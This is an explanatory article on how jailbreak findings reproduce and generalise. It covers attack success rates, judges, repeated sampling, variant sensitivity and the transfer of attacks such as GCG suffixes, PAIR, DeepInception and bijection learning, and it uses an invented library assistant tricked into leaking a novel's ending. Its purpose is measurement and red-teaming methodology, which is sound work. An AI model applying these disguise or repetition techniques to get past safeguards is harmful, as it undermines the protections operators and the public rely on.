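# How far a reproduced jailbreak generalises across model versions, interfaces and tool configurations

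## What a jailbreak finding is a finding about

Companies that sell assistants built on large language models train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and often put further checks around the models. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term slightly more narrowly, as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". It adds that some attacks work only in one setting and on one model, while others also work for other requests or on other models.

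Companies, academics and governments search for jailbreaks, a practice they call red teaming. Their findings usually reach the public as claims about a model, such as "researchers have jailbroken the company's new release". When someone repeats the attack and it works again, the finding looks solid. Whether it also holds for next month's version, the phone app, or the same model with web search depends on what the attack got past.

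### The path of one request

In an invented example, a public library offers its readers a chat assistant built on a commercial model, Quill 3, and forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels. Ana asks who the murderer is in a novel she has not finished, and the assistant declines. She then asks for a cast list for a stage version, with a note for each actor on the character's last scene. The assistant writes the list, and the note for the gardener reveals who the murderer is.

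Ana sends her request through an interface, in this case a page on the library's website. She could also have used a phone app or, with some programming, the API, which lets other software call the model. The library's software then adds a system prompt before her words. This prompt contains standing instructions from whoever built the application, including the rule about endings. A bookshop that runs Quill 3 without such a rule might give Ana the same answer, but that wouldn't be a jailbreak, because there would be no rule to get round.

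Next, an input classifier may screen the request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes classifiers in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* as smaller automated AI systems that detect prohibited tasks and harmful output. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. With checks like these, the same sentence from Ana could pass in a new conversation but trigger the classifier in one where she had uploaded a chapter.

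If nothing blocks the text, it reaches the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The weights determine both what the model can do, which may include recounting the plot, and its trained tendency to refuse. They produce probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the serving software draws a fragment from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Ana's cast list may therefore fail once and succeed five minutes later, even though nothing has changed.

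The model may call tools along the way. NIST describes an agent as a system that repeatedly processes the model's output to perform a task and feeds the results back in as new input. If the library's assistant can search the catalogue, and the entry for Ana's novel contains a full plot summary, the ending may have come from the catalogue rather than the model's weights. With the search switched off, the same request might produce the wrong culprit.

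An output classifier may then screen the answer, sometimes while the model is still generating it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through, and tells programmers to discard any partial output. An attacker would keep it, so anyone testing the system has to decide beforehand whether a partial answer, such as half a cast list, counts as a successful jailbreak.

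A blocked request may also go to another model. Anthropic's own apps do this by default for some kinds of request and notify the user, but programmers using the API must turn it on. If they do, the response includes the name of the model that produced it. The first handoff also leaves a marker in the reply, but according to Anthropic, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour afterwards without that marker. A tester who logs only the model she requested could therefore attribute a successful jailbreak to the wrong model.

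When Ana tells her friends that Quill 3 gives away endings, she claims more than she saw. She saw one configuration fail, meaning one build of the model with a particular system prompt, sampling settings, classifiers, interface and set of tools. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a system's response as R = L(P; φ). The response R of a system L depends on the prompt P and on φ, which is the system prompt, the temperature and any other settings that govern the system. Headlines about jailbreaks tend to leave out these settings.

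*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier evaluations had tested models without the filters that usually surround them in deployment. It tested attacks with filters on both input and output, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. A given product may not run the filter that detects a particular attack, but a success against the model alone may still be weak evidence about the product. The opposite mistake is to blame the model's weights for a gap in a classifier. This matters for pairs such as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

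### Names, snapshots and builds

The model's name is the only part of the configuration that headlines mention, and even that is ambiguous. A product name such as ChatGPT refers to whatever the company serves under it that day. A snapshot is a version that the company has frozen and given its own identifier. A build is the fixed set of weights, as served, that computed the answer.

Programmers pick a model by typing an identifier, which may refer to a fixed snapshot or to an alias that moves to newer models, and the two can look alike. `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a dated snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a frozen snapshot even though it has no date, because Anthropic changed the convention with the 4.6 generation, as its *Model IDs and versioning* explains. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names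 with every new release, on two weeks' notice. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a similar swap on 24 June 2026 behind `chat-latest`, which tracks the Instant model then in use in ChatGPT. In Anthropic's coding assistant, `opus` selects the latest Opus model. Two testers who send the same attack to the same name a month apart can therefore reach different weights.

A jailbreak finding needs a test date as well as a model identifier, because the identifier fixes only part of the configuration. Anthropic promises that the weights behind each identifier stay constant, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. If a model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, Anthropic says such a change is the most likely cause.

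The problem also arises with models that anyone can download, because each host sets up its own copy. A host that rounds the weights to save memory, for example, serves a different build under the same name. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) asks testers to record the numerical precision of the weights and the version of the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments.

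### Counting successes

One leaked ending is an anecdote. To say how often the cast-list request works, a librarian could try it on fifty novels and count. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of tested requests, or of attempts, that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. If J is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and P′ is the disguised version of a request P, then for n requests with one attempt each

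ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(L(Pᵢ′; φ), Pᵢ).

The judge compares the answer with the original request Pᵢ rather than with its disguised version, so an answer that satisfies only the disguised version counts as a failure.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on J. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small downloadable models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into less widely used languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent under a rule that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7 per cent when a language model scored the answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels in this setting, so 2.7 per cent can't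 be taken as the true rate either, but those 31 answers show that the keyword rule overcounts successes.

The count also needs a baseline. Suppose the library's assistant gives away 30 of 50 endings in response to the cast-list request and 5 of 50 in response to the plain question. The disguise would then have raised the rate by 50 percentage points, from 10 to 60 per cent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes this comparison in its design. Across all the systems and attacks in the benchmark, 11.08 per cent of answers to plain prompts were unsafe, against 18.65 per cent of answers to the same prompts in jailbreak form, so the rate without any attack was already more than half the rate with one.

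Even a carefully measured ASR describes only the trials behind it. "The request worked on 30 of these 50 novels" is what Chouldechova and colleagues call a descriptive statement. Concluding from it that the assistant spoils about 60 per cent of detective novels is an inference to a larger population, and it holds only if the 50 novels represent that population and the judge measures what it is meant to measure.

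Comparing published rates is even riskier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats attack success rate as a function of dataset, model, judge and protocol. It compares two attacks with published rates of 82.2 and 88.0 per cent. GPT-4 was the judge for both, but the requests, target model and protocol differed, so the gap does not show which attack is more effective.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

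The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes three ideas that people conflate in everyday speech. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means consistent results across studies that ask the same question and gather their own data. Generalizability is the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations.

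In the library, Ana reproduces her finding when she resends the stored request on the same page, under the same settings, and gets the ending again. A librarian elsewhere attempts a replication when she tries the cast list on fifty other novels, using an identical set-up and judging the answers herself. Anyone who tries the cast list on Quill 4, in the phone app or with the catalogue search switched off is testing whether the finding generalises.

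The distinction between reproducing and replicating a result is less clear for language models. Strictly speaking, Ana would reproduce an ASR by rescoring the saved answers, because sending the prompt again generates new data. But the National Academies allow that when identical numbers can't be expected, agreement within an accepted range of variation can be enough. A workable definition of reproducing a jailbreak is therefore that the same attack, under the same declared conditions, succeeds at about the same rate.

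Results that agree in this way can still be wrong. The National Academies give the example of an undetected error in code, which produces the same wrong number every time the code runs. A faulty judge also repeats its errors. Any team that reused the keyword rule on those translated requests could expect a figure near 96 per cent again, but would not learn from it whether the attack works.

Fang and colleagues provide the clearest example of attacks that reproduced well but varied widely in their success under other conditions. They rebuilt 30 published attacks as software modules and ran each one with the dataset, model, judge and protocol of its original paper. The success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, though overshoots and undershoots cancel in such an average, so individual attacks may have deviated more. They then ran all 30 against ten models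 with one dataset, one judge and one procedure. One attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 94 per cent of the time and several others never did, although every attack had already passed the check against its original paper.

The National Academies advise researchers to state the constraints they expect on generality by saying which features of a study others could vary without affecting the result and which must stay the same. Ana might guess that the choice of novel matters little and the catalogue search matters a lot, but someone would have to repeat the test with the search switched off to find out whether the search matters.

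### Prompt, technique and existence

"The jailbreak works on Quill 4 too" can mean three different things, and people often use evidence for one of them to support another.

The finding may mean that Ana's exact text, unchanged, gets endings out of Quill 4 in some stated configuration. This is the prompt claim. To test it, someone replays the stored text and applies the same judge. A success confirms the claim if Quill 4 itself, not a substitute, produced the answer, and if Quill 4 declines the plain question. Failed replays are evidence only against success rates above some level. For example, ten failures are quite compatible with a prompt that works one time in twenty.

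The broader technique claim is that disguising the question as a theatre document works on Quill 4 once someone has adapted the disguise to that model, perhaps by using programme notes instead of a cast list. An adapted version confirms the claim if it succeeds where the plain question fails in the same number of tries. The tester should write down what defines the technique before she starts, so that she doesn't count success with a different one, such as Morse code, as confirmation. Two hundred failed rewrites by a skilled tester are stronger evidence against the claim than five by a beginner, but neither is conclusive. The technique can also fail because the model is too weak to write a cast list, rather than because its safeguards work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* found systems on which the attacks added little to the unsafe rate or even seemed to lower it, and lists failure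 to interpret the transformed prompts among the possible reasons.

By Chouldechova and colleagues' definitions, replaying Ana's text is a transfer attack because she built it on one system and the test runs on another. Adapting the technique in response to Quill 4's answers is a direct attack because the attack is developed on the target itself.

The last claim is the existence claim, that some input gets endings out of Quill 4. Any successful method confirms it, with or without Ana's prompt, and no finite amount of testing can refute it. It is also very likely true even before testing, since Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. So Ana's discovery on Quill 3 adds very little support for it.

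The prompt claim covers one text, the technique claim covers a family of texts, and the existence claim covers every possible text. One working text is enough to establish any of them, but the wider the range, the more texts a refutation has to rule out. If Ana's own text works on Quill 4, all three claims hold there; if it fails, the technique and existence claims stay open. A company that blocks her text and announces that the jailbreak no longer works may not have blocked the technique. A critic who finds an unrelated trick on Quill 4 and reports that Ana's jailbreak generalises has shown only that some jailbreak works on Quill 4.

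## What reproducing a jailbreak establishes

Suppose a librarian resends Ana's cast-list request on the same page, under the same settings, and the assistant declines. This doesn't refute Ana's result, because the model picks its words partly at random. The request has some probability of working, and one try is too few to estimate it well. Repeated tries can narrow the estimate to a range for the conditions the librarian tested.

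### One try and many tries

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request that works one time in a hundred. Someone who sends it 90 times has about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success, and someone who sends it 400 times has about a 98 per cent chance. A success rate is therefore close to meaningless without the number of tries, since 1 per cent and 98 per cent can both describe the same request.

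Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. This is roughly true when a tester sends the same text in a fresh conversation each time and nothing else changes. It isn't true when an adaptive attack revises the prompt based on earlier answers, or when a service starts blocking an account after several suspicious requests. If the software stores its first answer and returns it nineteen more times, the twenty results count as a single observation.

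One try isn't enough to test a jailbreak, even with the temperature set to zero. At that setting the model always picks the likeliest next token, which should in theory remove the randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) checked this in *The Great Pretender* by sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5 per cent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5 per cent.

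### What a run of successes or failures rules out

One success is poor evidence of how often a jailbreak works, partly because people report the prompts that worked. If Ana had tried fifty prompts, each with a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would have been 64 per cent, and she would have told her friends about the one that worked. A fair count starts with the first resend. Five successes in five resends put the success rate, p, above 55 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and ten in ten put it above 74 per cent.

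Failures are much weaker evidence. If the librarian sends the request twenty times and gets twenty refusals, p could still be as high as 13.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a prompt with that success rate would fail twenty times in a row 5 per cent of the time ((1 − p)^20 = 0.05). Her refusals are therefore compatible with a prompt that has a 78 per cent chance of working at least once in ten tries.

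The same calculation gives the limits for longer runs:

| Straight failures | Highest p still compatible | Chance of success within ten tries at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 585 | 0.5% | 5% |

A tester needs about 585 failures in a row to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a jailbreak has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Twenty refusals in twenty replays of a reported prompt after a fix are far too few for a developer to make that claim and close the case.

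Most reproductions fall somewhere in between, and judging them means comparing two success rates. Suppose Ana's text works on 30 of 50 resends and the librarian's copy works on 24 of 50. With only 50 tries each, chance alone can easily produce that gap between 60 and 48 per cent, so it need not mean that the reproduction partly failed. The rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

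### Requests that differ in difficulty

The formula applies to a single request, but a benchmark contains many. If the assistant spoils five of ten novels 20 per cent of the time and never spoils the other five, the average p is 10 per cent. With that average, the formula predicts that ten tries at each novel will spoil 65 per cent of them. The true figure is about 45 per cent, because no number of tries will spoil the other five.

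An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much the spread of p matters. They tested 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models with 49 combinations of sampling settings, drawing 49 answers per request from each combination. The single-try success rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the odds for many requests but raised them for others from practically zero to slightly above it. Those small increases hardly affect the average, but they make at least one success in 49 tries much more likely. A tester who reproduces the single-try rate may therefore fail to reproduce the many-try rate.

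Estimating p separately for each request avoids the averaging problem but can make a request that rarely works look safe. A request that works one time in 300 will probably fail 100 times in a row. The tester then records p = 0, and the formula predicts that the request will never succeed, although it almost certainly would within 1,000 tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the error with three attacks, two target models, two judges and 159 requests. When they put rates from 100 tries per request into the formula, its predictions of the success rate at 1,000 tries were off by an average of 12.04 percentage points.

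Their remedy is to assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, the success rate within N tries is then approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − c · N^(−α),

where c depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero, and these give way only slowly as the tries mount up. With this method the average error fell to 1.66 points. For an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals, aimed at GPT-4.1-mini, the simple method predicted 77.2 per cent, the fitted curve predicted 89.4 and the real rate was 92.6. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers belong to one set of requests and one combination of attack, target and judge, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

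### What the judge adds

Every count also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored the translation attack at 96.0 per cent with the keyword rule and 2.7 per cent with a language model, which moved it from first to last among their eight attacks. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, was more lenient than the language model on the translation attack, scoring it at 62.7 per cent, but stricter on DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction. The classifier scored DeepInception at zero, while the language model scored it at 37.3 per cent.

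Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts a result. Let α now stand for the true share of successful answers, TPR for the share of these that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of unsuccessful answers that it wrongly passes. The expected result is then

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rate is 46 per cent for the first system, because the judge misses more successful attacks than it wrongly counts, and 60 per cent for the second, because it wrongly counts more than it misses.

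The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* combines several language models. Checked against human labels, it missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. A judge with those error rates would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent for any system, even one that never gave an unsafe answer. Yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65 per cent. The error rates from the labelled answers therefore can't hold across the whole benchmark, and nobody can use them to correct its results. MLCommons says readers shouldn't treat its absolute rates as precise.

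Retrying a request makes a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of unsuccessful answers as jailbreaks, and those mistakes are independent, fifty tries per request will make 39.5 per cent of requests look jailbroken when none of them was. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to argue that testers should validate the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best answer, not only the judge's verdicts on single answers.

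A judge can also contradict itself. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks on five open models, with two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. They count a prompt as successful only if k evaluations in a row come out as harmful. If r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise, then

ASR(k) = the share of prompts for which r₁ · r₂ · … · r_k = 1.

Most papers report ASR(1), the attack success rate when each prompt is evaluated once. One paper's abstract reports that this rate drops by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once, and its detailed results show drops of 12 to 24 points between one evaluation and ten. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96 to 80 per cent.

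When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared for every combination they tested, and they attribute all of it to randomness in the judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the jailbreaks themselves work only some of the time. With ten evaluations, Crescendo, which works up to its request over several turns, scored 86 per cent at judge temperature zero and 32 per cent at temperature one. The exact figures are doubtful, because the main text describes a set of ten prompts, on which one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points, while an appendix says there were 1,000 prompts. The models were also small or fairly old, with limited safety training. Even so, the drop disappeared so completely at temperature zero that anyone reproducing a rate should know the judge's temperature.

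They also tried repeating each prompt before adding it to the test set. Accepting only prompts that had passed ten times in a row, instead of once, raised the later ten-evaluation rate by 12 to 30 points. Ana could do much the same by resending her request ten times before telling anyone about it.

A language-model judge at temperature zero can still be consistently wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied how such judges perform when the attack, the target model or the data changes. Monteuuis and colleagues summarise it as finding that judges do, on average, only slightly better than a coin toss.

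### Budgets, rankings and plain requests

More tries can make a weaker attack look stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89 per cent with 392 answers per request to choose from, while a rival scored 31 per cent with only one. Feng and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1-mini the letter-changing attack starts behind ADV-LLM, a trained attack model, but has overtaken it by the fifteenth try. The ranking therefore depends on when the tester stops, even if both attacks get the same number of tries.

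Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the open model Vicuna by changing how many searches or answers each was allowed. An attack that repeatedly rephrases the request scored 64 per cent with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception scored 32 per cent with a single answer. When they cut rephrasing to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five answers, rephrasing scored 16 per cent and DeepInception 66. Rephrasing lost starting points as well as tries, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, and without repeated runs they claim no statistical significance. Still, a paper that reported only one of these comparisons could have presented it as proof that one attack beats the other.

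A request may succeed without a jailbreak if it is repeated enough times. In the same study, Llama 2 7B gave no successful answer to any of the 50 plain requests when asked once, whichever judge scored the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running such models, the share of requests with at least one success was 100 per cent under keyword matching, 80 per cent under the classifier and 50 per cent under the language-model judge. One author read the answers informally and estimated the share at about 42 per cent. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

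Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase comes from harmful answers that training had made rare and how much from garbled answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes. They see the 42 and 50 per cent figures as tentative evidence that rare harmful answers play a part. That seems reasonable, though the 42 per cent figure depends on one person's reading. Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result when they tried 160 plain requests fifty times each on the same small Llama 2 model at a very high temperature. At least one try succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge, so disguising the request may have contributed very little.

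### All the variants of one attack

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and a paper that reports one success rate usually gives the result for one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should publish the results for every variant they test. One of their two cases is bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a private letter code through examples and then makes the request in that code. The attacker chooses how many letters to leave unchanged and how many examples to give. Maple and colleagues tested 36 combinations of these settings on three small open models, with 100 requests.

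| Model | Best variant | Average variant | Requests that at least one variant unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They propose two figures to go with the usual rate. The first, variant sensitivity, is (best − mean) / best, which is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of them works. For Mistral-7B it is 0.80. The second, union coverage, is in the last column of the table.

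The sensitivity is the more worrying of the two for anyone trying to reproduce a result. On Mistral-7B, with ten letters left unchanged, the attack succeeded on 24 of 100 requests after one example and on none after two. A tester who misread the number of examples would report that the attack doesn't work.

Maple and colleagues argue that the best variant's success rate isn't enough, even if attackers would choose that variant, because it misses requests that others unlock. With PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best of three prompt templates reached 69 per cent, and all three together reached 88 per cent. But three templates also give each request three chances instead of one, and 36 letter codes give it 36. Running the best variant the same number of times might have closed some of the gap, but Maple and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their figures support publishing every variant, but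 don't show how much of the extra coverage comes from variety and how much from extra tries.

### Published rates that did not reproduce

Fang and colleagues copied each paper's own conditions and matched the published rates to within a fraction of a point on average. MLCommons ran all its attacks under the same conditions and in some cases couldn't reach the published rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* lists several reasons. Some papers count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, others require a substantive attempt, and others an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. Papers that agree on the definition may still use different judges. Some of the attacks are several years old, and their first targets may have been easier to break than current models. Attacks tuned on one model or family also don't always work on others.

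Poorly chosen settings are a less likely explanation, because MLCommons tried each attack's documented variants on about 15 development prompts and three models, then kept those with the highest success rates. But MLCommons doesn't say which attacks fell short or by how much, so readers can't tell which of the reasons it gives matters most. They also can't rerun the test, because MLCommons shows the attack prompts and code only to authorised reviewers, to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training models for the test.

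Results from the two releases of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark aren't directly comparable. The benchmark's main result is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe answers to plain prompts minus the share of safe answers under attack. It was 19.8 points for text systems in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. MLCommons says this drop isn't direct evidence that models became harder to jailbreak, because the tested systems, prompts, attacks and judge all differed between releases.

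The choice of systems alone could account for much of the change. The three smaller systems in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure. Three of the five large ones pulled the average down because they had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain prompts. Three systems are too few to show that small models haven't improved. To measure the change, someone would have to run the same attacks and prompts on old and new systems with the same judge.

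### What a report has to declare

Nguyen and colleagues set out a detailed record for reproducing a test, and Monteuuis and colleagues a short checklist on repetition and the judge. Combined with the problems above, they suggest that a report on a jailbreak should state at least:

- the model identifier, the date, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the interface, the tools and any known filters, plus the numerical precision and tokenizer for a downloaded model;
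- the requests and how the tester chose them, with the text in the hands of an auditor if it is too dangerous to publish;
- the version of the attack and its settings, with a result for every variant tried;
- what counts as a success, and whether the percentage refers to answers or to requests with at least one successful answer;
- the judge's version, instructions, temperature and threshold, the number of verdicts per answer, its error rates for each target and attack, and whether the same model also guided the attack;
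- the number of tries and parallel searches per request, and the rule for stopping;
- the outcome for each request, and how much the rate varied when the tester repeated the whole run.

The report also needs a control that omits the jailbreak but allows the same number of tries. In the earlier library example, the cast-list request revealed 30 of 50 endings and the plain question revealed 5. Suppose the librarian sent the cast-list request up to ten times per novel and the plain question only once. If the plain question had a 10 per cent chance of revealing the ending each time it was asked, ten tries would reveal about 65 per cent of the endings, more than the 60 per cent that the cast-list request revealed. If instead the assistant always reveals the same five endings, ten tries would still reveal only 10 per cent. A single-try control can't distinguish these cases, so she has to ask the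 plain question ten times as well.

A control also exposes requests that were never forbidden, where a jailbreak has no safeguard to bypass. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" requests that included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of its ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

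Finally, the report has to count every attempt, including failed calls, retries and abandoned attempts. If Ana writes that her request worked three times out of three, readers can infer with 95 per cent confidence that it works at least 37 per cent of the time. If she actually sent it sixty times and reported only the three successes, the same calculation gives a rate of at most about 12 per cent.

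## Why a jailbreak works on some models and not on others

Suppose a friend of Ana's sends the cast-list request to a bookshop's assistant, which has the same rule about endings but runs another company's model. If the assistant names the murderer, the jailbreak has transferred from a source model, where Ana found it, to a target model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that transfer attracts attackers because they can develop an attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then use it unchanged on a larger commercial one. Whether that works depends partly on the attack and partly on how the two models were made.

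### Suffixes built for one model

In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a suffix, which usually looks like gibberish, to a forbidden request. GCG finds the suffix by repeatedly swapping tokens, using the model's gradients to work out which swaps make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't run GCG directly on a closed commercial model. But Zou and colleagues claimed that suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial ones.

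Two 2024 papers then cast doubt on how well jailbreaks transfer between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy titled theirs *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, and Schaeffer and colleagues reported failures to find transferable image jailbreaks for models that read both pictures and text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) cite both papers in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* when they call transfer inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against models with heavy safety training.

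Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, compared GCG with PAIR, whose rewritten prompts are readable text. They developed both attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on six other models, using 520 harmful requests.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7% | 67.3% |
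| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

The suffixes almost never worked on a larger version of the source model, yet they nearly always worked on Vicuna and Mistral. Success rates for the readable prompts varied much less. These rates come from a keyword rule, which can overcount successes, and PAIR's answers scored low for actual harm. There is also no rate for requests without a jailbreak, so the rates on Vicuna and Mistral may be high partly because those models refuse little anyway. On GPT-4, GCG's success rate rose from 27.2 to 87 per cent with a different set of requests.

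Lin and colleagues think the suffixes overfit the source model. To test this, they measured how much each token in a request affects the intent a model infers. They added an unfinished sentence about the intent, deleted one token at a time from the request, and recorded how much the model's predictions for the missing word changed. In a request about building a bomb, the words "build" and "bomb" accounted for 58 per cent of the total effect on the source model. After GCG added its suffix, the two words accounted for only 15 per cent and the suffix for 63. On the larger model in the same family, the suffix's share fell to 35 per cent and the two words' share rose to 26. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the source model from 63 to 40 per cent, so its effect depended on the exact order of its tokens.

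The explanation is plausible, but one request isn't enough to establish it. Over the whole benchmark, the shift in importance between source and target was only about 28 per cent smaller for PAIR than for GCG, which seems too small to explain why PAIR succeeded 40 times as often on the larger Llama. Lin and colleagues also built an attack that replaces harmless words with synonyms instead of adding a long sequence. It succeeded on GPT-4 97.7 per cent of the time by the keyword rule, and 63.6 per cent when GPT-4 also had to judge the answer harmful. They report an average of 2.9 to 5 queries per success, so these rates don't measure how often a single replay of a fixed text works.

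The direction of transfer matters too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which had weaker safety training, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Even within one model, some suffixes unlocked many more requests than others. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix searches, found almost no transfer in either direction between a model and a copy with an adapter (a small set of added weights). The adapter seems to be part of the defence, so suffixes might still work with an adapter trained for another purpose.

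### Strong jailbreaks and similar models

Angell and colleagues looked for a general rule that would predict transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

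They distinguish a jailbreak's strength on a model, μ, from its success there, δ. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores of the ten answers, then

μ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10 and δ = the highest of the ten scores.

A prompt that gets one perfect answer and nine refusals has a success of 1 but a strength of only 0.1.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation. They took the representation at the last token, 80 per cent of the way through the layers, and found the 100 other prompts whose representations lay closest to it. They then checked how far two models agree about these neighbours:

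similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either.

If each model has a list of 100 neighbours for a prompt and 60 appear on both lists, the lists contain 140 different prompts, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. The measure works for models of different sizes because it compares neighbours rather than the numbers themselves. The harmless prompts also keep the measure from only showing that two models refuse the same things.

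Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on each source model predicts its success on each target model. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

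The AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and those 50 were also the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. Angell and colleagues chose the 80 per cent depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relation may look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

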